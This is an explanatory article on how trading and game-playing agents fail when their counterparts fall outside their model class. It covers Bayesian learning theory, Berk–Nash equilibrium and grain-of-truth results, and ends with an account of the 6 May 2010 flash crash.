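# How trading and game-playing agents behave when counterparts fall outside their model class

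## What it means for a counterpart to fall outside an agent's model

Programs that trade, play cards or negotiate act on some expectation of what the other side will do next. Opponent modelling is the branch of AI research that studies how they form it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a model of another agent as a function from the history of the interaction to a prediction, usually of the other agent's next action, sometimes of its goal or style of play. No designer can allow for every possible function, so the designer picks a family of them, by hand or through the choice of training data, and the agent searches within that family. The family is the agent's model class, the set of counterpart behaviours it can represent. A counterpart is outside the class when its behaviour matches no member of the set, and the learner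 is then misspecified.

### Where a model class comes from

The simplest model class is a list of a few complete strategies, each with a starting probability set by the designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to shift weight towards the strategies that best predicted the observed moves. A few observations are often enough to identify the right strategy if it is on the list. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) state that an agent learns to predict the others if its starting probabilities contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the others' actual strategies some positive probability. Even an infinite list can omit an opponent's actual strategy. For example, an agent that estimates how often an opponent bluffs has a hypothesis for every frequency between 0 and 1, but none for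 an opponent who bluffs only after losing a hand.

A simplified version of a game, usually used because the full game is too big to compute, also fixes a model class. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the poker variant with free choice of bet size, has around 10^160 decision points. For one experiment, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) cut the choices to four: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. That left about 4.4 × 10^13 distinguishable situations. An agent that works out its strategy in such a game has no planned response to a half-pot bet, because the bet is missing from its model rather than rated unlikely.

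A trained neural network's model class may be only implicit in the situations it encountered during training. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the population of opponents an agent trains against determines which opponents it can handle. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, provides a narrow population. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) explains that an agent trained this way makes a poor teammate because it is brittle and inflexible with a partner who acts differently. The boundary of this kind of model class is blurry, because a network returns an action for any input, and the action is sometimes good even in a situation the network never encountered. Finding the boundary therefore requires testing the agent, not just examining its design.

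### The opponent who alternates

A misspecified learner can do worse than one that learns nothing. For example, an agent must guess which face of a coin its opponent will show next. It believes that the opponent shows heads independently each round with a fixed probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and it initially considers the two equally likely. The opponent actually alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads.

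Before the first round, the agent assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so it guesses at random. The opponent shows heads. The hypothesis that the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7 now has a weight of (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7 by Bayes' rule. The predicted probability of another heads is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the agent guesses heads, but the opponent shows tails. One heads and one tails are equally likely under both hypotheses (0.7 × 0.3), so the weight of each returns to 0.5.

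| Round | Weight on the 0.7 hypothesis | Predicted chance of heads | Guess | Shown | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | random | heads | half the time |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | heads | tails | never |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | random | heads | half the time |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | heads | tails | never |

The agent is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More data never improves this, because the agent's beliefs depend only on the gap between the number of heads and tails, which never exceeds one.

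Adding a hypothesis does not necessarily help either. If the list also includes a fair coin, then after 100 rounds that coin fits the record about 6,000 times better than either of the others, and the agent becomes almost certain of it. But after each heads, the small weight left on the other two still favours 0.7, so the predicted chance of heads is slightly above one half. If the agent always backs the likelier face, it guesses heads and loses again. Its score is still 25%, although it is far more confident. If the original agent is given the alternating strategy instead, with a starting probability of just 1%, its prior contains a grain of truth, and it guesses wrong only in rounds 2 and 4.

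How much a wrong list of hypotheses hurts an agent also depends on the task. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) considers an opponent who alternates left and right, and an agent whose only hypotheses are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Each hypothesis is correct about half the time. If the task is to match the opponent's move once, the agent succeeds by the second move at the latest, because both hypotheses predict that move correctly. If the agent's only hypothesis is instead "right, left, right, left", it picks the opposite move every time and never completes the task, though it always calculates that its next move will succeed.

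### Rare events, noise and behaviour the model cannot express

A surprising move can occur even when the agent's model is correct. An opponent who shows heads 70% of the time will produce five tails in about one of every 400 sequences of five rounds. A model with the correct 70% rate already allows for this, so the agent should leave it unchanged. Noise is a separate source of surprise. If an opponent means to show heads every time but slips in one round out of twenty, no better model could predict which rounds will go wrong, and the agent only needs to include a 5% error rate.

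Every face the alternating opponent shows had a probability of at least 0.3 under both hypotheses, so no single round is surprising. But neither hypothesis can represent the order of the faces. The agent's sure losses come in rounds 2, 4, 6 and so on, and anyone who kept a record could predict them. The best sign that a counterpart is outside the model class is that the agent's errors could have been predicted from information it already had.

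An agent cannot tell from its beliefs that every hypothesis on its list is wrong, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other. Albrecht and Stone list this as a standing weakness of the method. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which a hypothesis assigned probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to five observed moves. None is zero, so the agent cannot reject the hypothesis outright, even though it may be false. The failure is at least visible when the hypotheses assign zero probability to observed moves. If the list contains only "always A" and "always B", a counterpart who switches between the two drives both probabilities to zero, and the beliefs become undefined.

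Noise and misspecification can also be hard to tell apart. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that infers what a person wants from how the person pushes it. In one scenario, the person wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot's set of possible goals doesn't include distance from the table. Their method estimates both the person's goal and how well any available goal explains the pushes. When every goal explains them badly, the robot treats its interpretation as unreliable. They concede that a person may want something outside the set while pushing in a way that one of the available goals explains fairly well, and the robot will then attribute the mismatch to slight noise. A richer set of goals makes this mistake more likely, since one of them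 will nearly always fit a short record of pushes.

### Some terms from game theory

If the guesser in the coin game wins a dollar for each right guess and loses a dollar for each wrong one, the game is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. For example, the best response to someone who always shows heads is to guess heads. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In the coin game's equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal odds, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

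Timbers and colleagues define the value of a two-player zero-sum game as what a player can expect when both sides play optimally, which is zero dollars here. Exploitability is how far a strategy's expected payoff falls below that value against the opponent best suited to beat it. Someone who always guesses heads loses a dollar a round to an opponent who always shows tails, so the exploitability is one dollar a round. It is zero for the random guesser and 50 cents a round for the agent with two hypotheses. Alternating between heads and tails is a best response to that agent, because the opponent is certain to win only in rounds that bring the counts of heads and tails closer together, and at most half of all rounds can do that.

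Exploitability measures the worst case but does not measure how hard the worst case is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play scores the same as a program that always resigns.

Playing an equilibrium strategy lets an agent avoid modelling its opponents, but only in some games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the other player does. The random guesser breaks even against the alternating opponent without having a model of it. But it also only breaks even against someone who shows heads every time, whom it could have exploited. The guarantee covers the game in which the agent computed the equilibrium, so an equilibrium of a simplified game does not automatically protect an agent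 in the full one. And where players share interests, there can be many equilibria, and players who follow different ones can all do badly. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

### Four failures

An agent overreacts when it changes its beliefs or actions much more than the evidence about the counterpart warrants. Short lists of hypotheses make overreaction more likely, because any probability one hypothesis loses must go to the others. If the coin-guessing agent's two hypotheses were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, a single heads would move it from even odds to 99% certainty, and a single tails after that would return it to even odds.

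Freezing means withdrawing, pausing or refusing to act because the situation is not recognised. The term comes from robotics, where Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the freezing robot problem. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. One cause is a planner that forecasts the pedestrians' movements separately from the robot's. People make room for one another, but such a planner cannot predict that a crowd will part to let the robot through. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) treats a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder form of the same problem, and cites an experiment in which performance worsened threefold at densities where another study saw no literal freezing.

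A counterpart exploits an agent when it repeatedly profits from an error the agent makes predictably, so one lucky win does not count. The counterpart need not understand the error. The alternating opponent, for example, collects its 50 cents a round without observing the agent. A counterpart that does understand the error can look for ways to profit more.

Miscoordination is loss that arises because agents follow incompatible conventions, even though none is exploiting another's weakness. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on different rules for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow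 a sound rule and still block an emergency vehicle, but because the clash was built in, the 77.5% failure rate is weak evidence of how often such clashes occur on real roads.

### Evidence that the model was at fault

All four failures can have other causes, such as a software bug or a badly chosen goal that the agent pursues exactly as given. The most direct test is to give the agent a correct model of its counterpart, change nothing else, and see whether the failure goes away. Albrecht and colleagues base their analysis on this comparison, using one agent that knows the other players' true strategies and another that has the same planning method and payoffs but only its own hypotheses about those strategies. Since a planning bug or a bad objective would affect both agents, any gap between them comes from the second agent's hypotheses and its beliefs about them.

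Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, against algorithms whose internal beliefs the researchers could read. On 54 decisions taken from recorded games, GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected of it, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the opponent's actual expectation. It did worse with shuffled expectations than with correct ones, so the improvement came from the content and not just from having an extra number in the prompt. GPT-5.4 evidently understood the goal and could act on a good forecast, but it lacked a good forecast of its own.

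That still does not show that the opponent was outside the class. When the researchers also supplied the opponents' rules, GPT-5.4 computed their action probabilities almost exactly at nearly every test point, so it could represent those opponents once told about them and may just have needed more rounds. A learner whose class contains the truth should improve with experience, whereas the coin-guessing agent is as bad after a million rounds as after two. Evidence that a counterpart is outside the class should therefore also include errors that persist with experience and good results against counterparts that fit the class. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained in self-play did very well with themselves in a cooking game based on Overcooked. With a partner that imitated human play, they did significantly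 worse than agents designed for that partner, and the pattern was similar but weaker with real people. The agents' success with themselves makes a general bug an unlikely explanation.

Evaluations need to score forecasts, choices and payoffs separately, because payoffs alone can make an agent's model of its counterpart look better or worse than it is. In a two-action game, every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same choice, so an agent can win with a poor model. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good play, and its results improved in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. Its forecasts of the opponent's next action were still worse than a constant guess of 50%.

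Nobody can rerun a market crash with a better-informed algorithm, so the evidence about such events is indirect. It consists of documents that show what the program could represent and records of counterparts doing something else. Even with both, the cause of the program's behavior may be its objective rather than its model. A program ordered to sell quickly at any price will do so however well it can forecast the buyers.

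## What theory predicts when the true opponent is not among the hypotheses

If a learner's hypotheses are all false and its observations are independent draws from a fixed source, it ends up putting nearly all its belief on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as R. H. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966). How useful this learning is depends on what "closest" means.

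### The closest wrong hypothesis

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome x has true probability p(x) and a hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Each term compares the true probability with the hypothesis's probability, weighted by how often the outcome really occurs. The divergence is zero if the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen.

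For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a learner's only hypotheses are 70% and 30%, the 70% hypothesis is closer to the truth. Its divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023, compared with 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) gives a short argument for why Bayesian beliefs follow this measure. With two hypotheses and even starting odds, the odds after n observations are a product of n ratios, each of which is the probability one hypothesis gave to an observation divided by the probability the other gave it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. The odds in favour of the closer hypothesis therefore grow roughly like e raised to the power n times that difference. For the 60% coin the difference is 0.169,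 so after 100 tosses the odds in favour of 70% are typically around 23 million to one, even though 70% is ten percentage points too high.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

If the coin is fair, both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.087, and Berk's theorem doesn't determine which one the learner will believe. The learner usually comes to favor one anyway.

Each heads multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tails divides them by the same number. The log-odds after any number of tosses are therefore

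ln(7/3) × (heads − tails) = 0.847 × (heads − tails).

With a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails moves up or down by one with equal probability, which makes the log-odds a random walk. To be more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, the learner needs odds above 99 to 1, which means a gap of more than ln(99) / 0.847 = 5.4. The gap after 100 tosses is always even, so it must be at least 6, which happens unless there are 48 to 52 heads. Those five counts have probabilities of 0.074, 0.078, 0.080, 0.078 and 0.074, which add up to 0.38, so the learner has about a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis.

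Suppose 100 flips give 53 heads. That would be unremarkable for a fair coin, but the learner is now 99.4% sure that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If that were true, 53 heads would be 3.7 standard deviations below the expected count. This doesn't reduce the learner's confidence because the 30% hypothesis fits the flips even worse.

More tosses make the learner more confident. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that it is over 99% sure of one hypothesis is about 96%. It also keeps changing its mind, since a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. The favourite changes about 3.5 times on average in the first 100 tosses but only about 39 times in the first 10,000, so the spells of false certainty get longer. (The opponent who alternates heads and tails never sets this off, because its gap never exceeds one.)

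A near-tie behaves much like an exact tie for a long time. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the 70% hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth and will eventually win. The number of heads minus tails drifts upwards by an average of 0.02 per toss, while its random spread grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The drift takes about 2,500 tosses to match the spread.

Whether the learner's beliefs cost it money depends on how it uses them. If it only guesses the next face, it is right half the time, which is the best anyone can do with a fair coin. But it will pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when its favoured face comes up, even though the ticket is worth only 50 cents.

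### When the agent's actions change what it sees

Berk's learner only watches. A trader or a poker player also acts, and its actions affect which observations it gets. Esponda and Pouzo extend Berk's result to this case. Let σ(x) be the probability that a player chooses action x, Q(y | x) the true probability of consequence y after that action, given what the other players are doing, and Q_θ(y | x) the probability according to hypothesis θ. The divergence becomes

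K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

The full version also averages over private signals that players may receive before acting. The weight σ(x) is new, and it lets a hypothesis be badly wrong about actions the player never takes without any effect on its score.

A set of strategies, one per player, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every player has some belief that meets two conditions:

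1. The player's strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ) for the strategies actually in use.

Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires the belief to be correct.

Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist who has no costs and can charge a price of 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so revenue is 68 or 20, and the monopolist should always charge 2. It believes that average sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both true points has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges. Because Esponda and Pouzo assume normally distributed noise, minimising K means minimising the squared error in predicted sales, weighted by how often the monopolist charges each price.

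| Belief | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Price it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After charging only 2: a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| After charging only 10: a from 33 to 37, b from 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Equilibrium: a = 40, b = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |
| True demand | 68 | 20 | 2 |

The monopolist cannot settle on either price. If it always charges 2, the line that best fits its sales is too flat, which makes 10 look better. If it always charges 10, the sales figures make 2 look better. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and the resulting belief makes it indifferent between the two prices.

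The average loss is only 1.33 per period, or 2% of revenue, and the monopolist would have trouble noticing it. Actual revenue in equilibrium averages (35 × 68 + 20) / 36 = 66.7, exactly what the monopolist expects. It slightly underestimates revenue at the low price and greatly overestimates it at the high price, but the two errors cancel on average. To find the problem, it would have to check its forecasts separately for each price.

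### Behaviour that never settles

Yaw Nyarko had already shown in *Learning in Mis-specified Models and the Possibility of Cycles* (1991) that the behaviour of a monopolist like this can cycle forever. Esponda and Pouzo treat Nyarko's model as a special case of theirs in which no single price is a steady state.

In their example, the monopolist has a long sales record and always charges whatever price looks best. If fewer than one in 36 of its past prices were 10, the best-fitting line is flat enough to make 10 attractive. It charges 10, sales are very poor, and the line gets steeper. Once the share of high prices exceeds one in 36, the monopolist goes back to 2 until the share has fallen again. The long-run frequencies of the two prices approach the equilibrium, but the monopolist never stops switching between them. It loses 48 in revenue each time it charges 10, whereas a correctly specified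 learner would eventually conclude that 10 is a bad price.

### Wrong models that cost a lot, and some that cost nothing

Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is closer to trading. A buyer bids for an item without knowing its value, and the sale goes through if the bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. Sellers of better items ask for more, but in all of the buyer's hypotheses, the ask and the value are unrelated, so the real sellers are outside the buyer's model class.

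In an invented example, asks are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each item is worth 20 more to the buyer than the seller asks. A bid of x then buys items worth x/2 + 20 on average, so the expected profit is (x/100) × (20 − x/2). The best bid is 20, for a profit of 2 per round. If the misspecified buyer sees the value of every item, sold or not, it uses the overall average of 70 and bids 35, and its profit falls to 0.875. If it sees only the values of items it buys, its sample contains mostly cheap items, which lowers its estimate and then its next bid. Its bids settle at 13.3, for a profit of 1.78. The buyer earns more with less data because its two errors partly offset each other.

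A wrong model can also be harmless if its error doesn't affect the quantity that the decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who faces a progressive tax schedule but believes that it is a straight line. The best-fitting line has the right average slope around the taxpayer's actual income, and the choice of effort depends only on that slope, so the taxpayer chooses the optimal effort. This result relies on normally distributed income shocks. A taxpayer who instead believes that tax is a fixed share of income works too hard, because they treat the average rate as the marginal rate, which is actually higher.

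### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game satisfying their assumptions has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria. The second result requires small random disturbances to payoffs, which make behaviour change smoothly as beliefs change. It doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle down.

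A partial converse also holds. For a given equilibrium, there are starting beliefs from which play converges to it with certainty, if players are allowed optimisation mistakes that vanish over time. This requires all of a player's best-fitting hypotheses to predict the same consequences for the actions the player actually takes. The fair coin example violates that condition because its two best-fitting hypotheses put the chance of heads at 70% and 30%.

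At least one hypothesis must give positive probability to everything that can happen, and any hypothesis that rules out a possible event must have close neighbours that don't. This assumption matters a good deal for artificial agents, because without it a Berk–Nash equilibrium may not exist. Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three-quarters of the time. The agent considers two hypotheses: either A never succeeds and B succeeds three-quarters of the time, or both succeed a quarter of the time. Payoffs are such that the first hypothesis favours A and the second favours B. This game has no Berk–Nash equilibrium. A single success with A permanently eliminates the first hypothesis, after which the agent always chooses B and expects it to succeed a quarter of the time, however often it does.

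The theorems also assume that each player believes the environment is stationary, and in the basic version players maximise only their current payoff, so nobody tries to influence what others learn. The theorems therefore don't cover the counterpart a trading firm would worry about most, one who acts now to make the firm's program draw the wrong conclusion later.

### When the truth is on the list

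*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies the case where players' initial beliefs do not rule out how their opponents actually play. The players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and see everyone's actions. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected discounted payoff.

Their exact condition, absolute continuity, requires every player's beliefs to give positive probability to any set of infinite histories that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy it, because a player who gives the others' true strategies a positive starting probability w assigns at least w × p to any event whose true probability is p.

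Under this condition, players eventually predict future play accurately. Because each player also chooses the best reply to those predictions, play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy.

If the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives the true opponent some positive weight w, then its overall probability for any history is at least w times the true probability. The expected divergence of its forecasts from the truth, summed over all rounds, therefore can't exceed ln(1/w), which is about 4.6 for w = 1%, even in an infinite game. Against a fair coin, the forecasts of the learner with the 70% and 30% hypotheses diverge from the truth by about 0.087 per toss in the long run, so the total has no upper limit.

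However, the calculation doesn't show when the errors will occur. An opponent might play predictably for a million rounds and then change, and a learner that gave this strategy a probability of 1% at the start would still give the change a low probability when it came. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and repeated games often have many.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

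A learner can easily include a particular opponent in its list of hypotheses. This is harder when the opponent is also a learner, because each list must then contain the best reply to beliefs over the hypotheses on the other list.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher in a single round but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. If the list consists of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect for ever after, then the best reply to any beliefs over the list is also on it. Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, makes the list more realistic, but the learner's best reply is no longer on it. For instance, a player who has defected might now want to try cooperating again in case the other is playing tit-for-tat,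 and no strategy on the list does that.

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

The reasoning is easiest to see in the coin-guessing game, usually called matching pennies, where the guesser is the "matcher" and the opponent is the "mismatcher". Suppose both players have the same list of possible strategies and can learn to predict any strategy on it. Suppose also that for each deterministic strategy on the list, the list includes another that shows the opposite face after every history. If the matcher's best reply is deterministic and on the list, then its opposite is on the list too. A mismatcher playing that opposite would win every round. But the matcher can learn to predict any strategy on the list, so it would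 eventually start matching the mismatcher's choices. These outcomes contradict each other, so a deterministic best reply can't be on the list. Adding it doesn't help, because the mismatcher then has more strategies to consider, and the same argument applies to the longer list.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the theorem to a large class of repeated games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a partial answer by pointing out that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal to play, not every strategy on the list. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The obstacle therefore seems most serious in games where players want to outguess each other.

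### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a list that is very large and closed under best replies. They use a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers queries about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number. The programs can query the same oracle, which could lead to a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the less likely one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such a query at random, with equal odds. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

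The list contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains the best replies to those strategies, because finding a best reply only requires comparing the expected values of actions, which the oracle can do. When two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say in their 2025 follow-up, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, that the 2016 paper neither correctly formulated nor proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They prove that in any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this list converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing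 each face about half the time.

Wyeth and colleagues also explain how this fits with Nachbar's theorem. One of Nachbar's conditions is, roughly, that for every randomising strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the randomising one always makes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's list fails this condition because it includes randomising strategies with no such counterpart. Another known obstacle arises when payoffs are shifted by small random amounts. Two actions are then almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players don't randomise, and in matching pennies they can't both predict each other and play their best replies. The new result avoids this obstacle by not allowing arbitrary shifts of this kind, which is a real restriction because few actual payoffs are so exact.

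This result does not provide a method for building agents. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it can never compute how close the approximation is. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify. For example, two trading firms that wrote their programs separately have no reason to share one.

A grain of truth is also not enough if players have to discover the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The mismatcher always shows heads, and the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails. The mismatcher wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by showing tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because its prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, and it can't get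 evidence against that belief while it keeps to the routine. Agents converge to approximate equilibrium if they instead use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, acting on it for a while, and then picking again. The randomness leads them to try actions that look bad given their overall beliefs.

### Which failures the theorems predict

Berk's theorem predicts overreaction more directly than any other failure. When the best hypotheses are tied or nearly tied, a misspecified learner becomes extremely confident on evidence that should leave it unsure, and sometimes reverses its conclusion. The theorem is only about beliefs, so it does not cover exploitation, freezing or miscoordination.

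Esponda and Pouzo's results, together with Nyarko's cycles, predict errors that others could exploit. The monopolist returns to a bad price on a schedule that an outsider could work out, and the buyer who bids 35 overpays for as long as the game lasts. The theory doesn't predict whether anyone will notice and exploit these errors, because it includes no players who try to manipulate what others learn. Players with misspecified models may also miscoordinate, but the theorems don't predict when.

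Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that exploitation and miscoordination eventually stop if the condition holds, because players who predict each other well can correct both. It allows any amount of either before then, and even afterwards the players may be stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Nachbar's theorem implies that in games where players try to outguess each other, learners will often be outside each other's model classes, but it does not predict which failure will follow. The reflective-oracle results show that agents can in principle avoid this mismatch, but they do not predict what happens to agents that can't.

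None of the results predicts freezing. The agents in these models have to act in every round, and Bayes' rule gives them no way to conclude that all their hypotheses are wrong. Such an agent would withdraw only if one of its hypotheses implied that withdrawing was worthwhile. The mismatcher that never departs from its routine comes closest, but it keeps to the routine because it is confident in a false belief about the alternatives, not because it fails to recognise its situation.

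## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour, with no news to explain either move. At the worst point the main indices were down 9%, a loss of over a trillion dollars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* The crash is an unusually well-documented case of programs trading with counterparts they weren't built for. Some of the programs stopped trading, which none of the theorems about misspecified learners predicts.

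### The E-mini and its intermediaries

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls, so at that day's prices a contract gave exposure to about $55,000 of shares. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. The platform's order book lists the prices and quantities of unfilled offers to buy and sell, but not the traders' names. When the book contains many offers, the market has high liquidity, meaning that people can trade immediately without moving the price much.

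Market makers supply many of these offers. They buy slightly below the going price, sell slightly above it, and try to end the day with almost no position. High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day without building up large positions, but their programs are faster and trade far more often. Neither group had any duty to keep trading E-minis when conditions got bad.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds account-level data. The two sources aren't fully independent, because the regulators' staffs drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis.

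Markets were already nervous by early afternoon, and offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than half their morning level. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. It sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of that size, the group's traders had considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

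The first buyers included high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, as well as arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders sold some 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and the price fell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but their net holdings rose by only about 200.

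By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with the kind of auction that opens each trading day. The price steadied and soon rose. The fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts on the way down, sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its 2:32 price.

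### A seller that took volume for liquidity

The 9% rule contains a simple model of the other traders, in which heavy volume means plenty of buyers and a seller can safely speed up. This is true when the volume comes from people who want to own the contracts. But volume is a poor guide to the number of buyers when intermediaries are passing the same contracts to one another, and the rule had no way to represent a market with high volume and few buyers.

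Data from Kirilenko and colleagues show that traders exchanged an average of about 99 contracts a second, or 5,900 a minute, on the three days before the crash. At that pace, the program's rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to finish. During the fall, the program sold an average of about 2,600 a minute.

Some of the extra volume may have come from the program itself. Suppose other traders produce B contracts of volume a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, counting the first sale and every resale. If S is the program's sales per minute and V is total volume, then V = B + kS. The rule sets S at 9% of the previous minute's V. If the two settle down, they settle at

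V = B / (1 − 0.09k).

With no resales, k is 1 and volume is only 10% higher than it would have been. With k = 5 it is 82% higher, and with k = 10 it is ten times as high. Above k = 11.1, volume never settles, and the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. The true k is hard to estimate because other frightened sellers were also raising the volume. But k clearly rose as final buyers became scarcer, because intermediaries had to resell contracts more often, and under the rule each resale led the program to sell more.

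### Intermediaries that met a seller who ignored price

The intermediaries could not absorb a sale of this size. On the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues examined, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders, probably mostly arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess.

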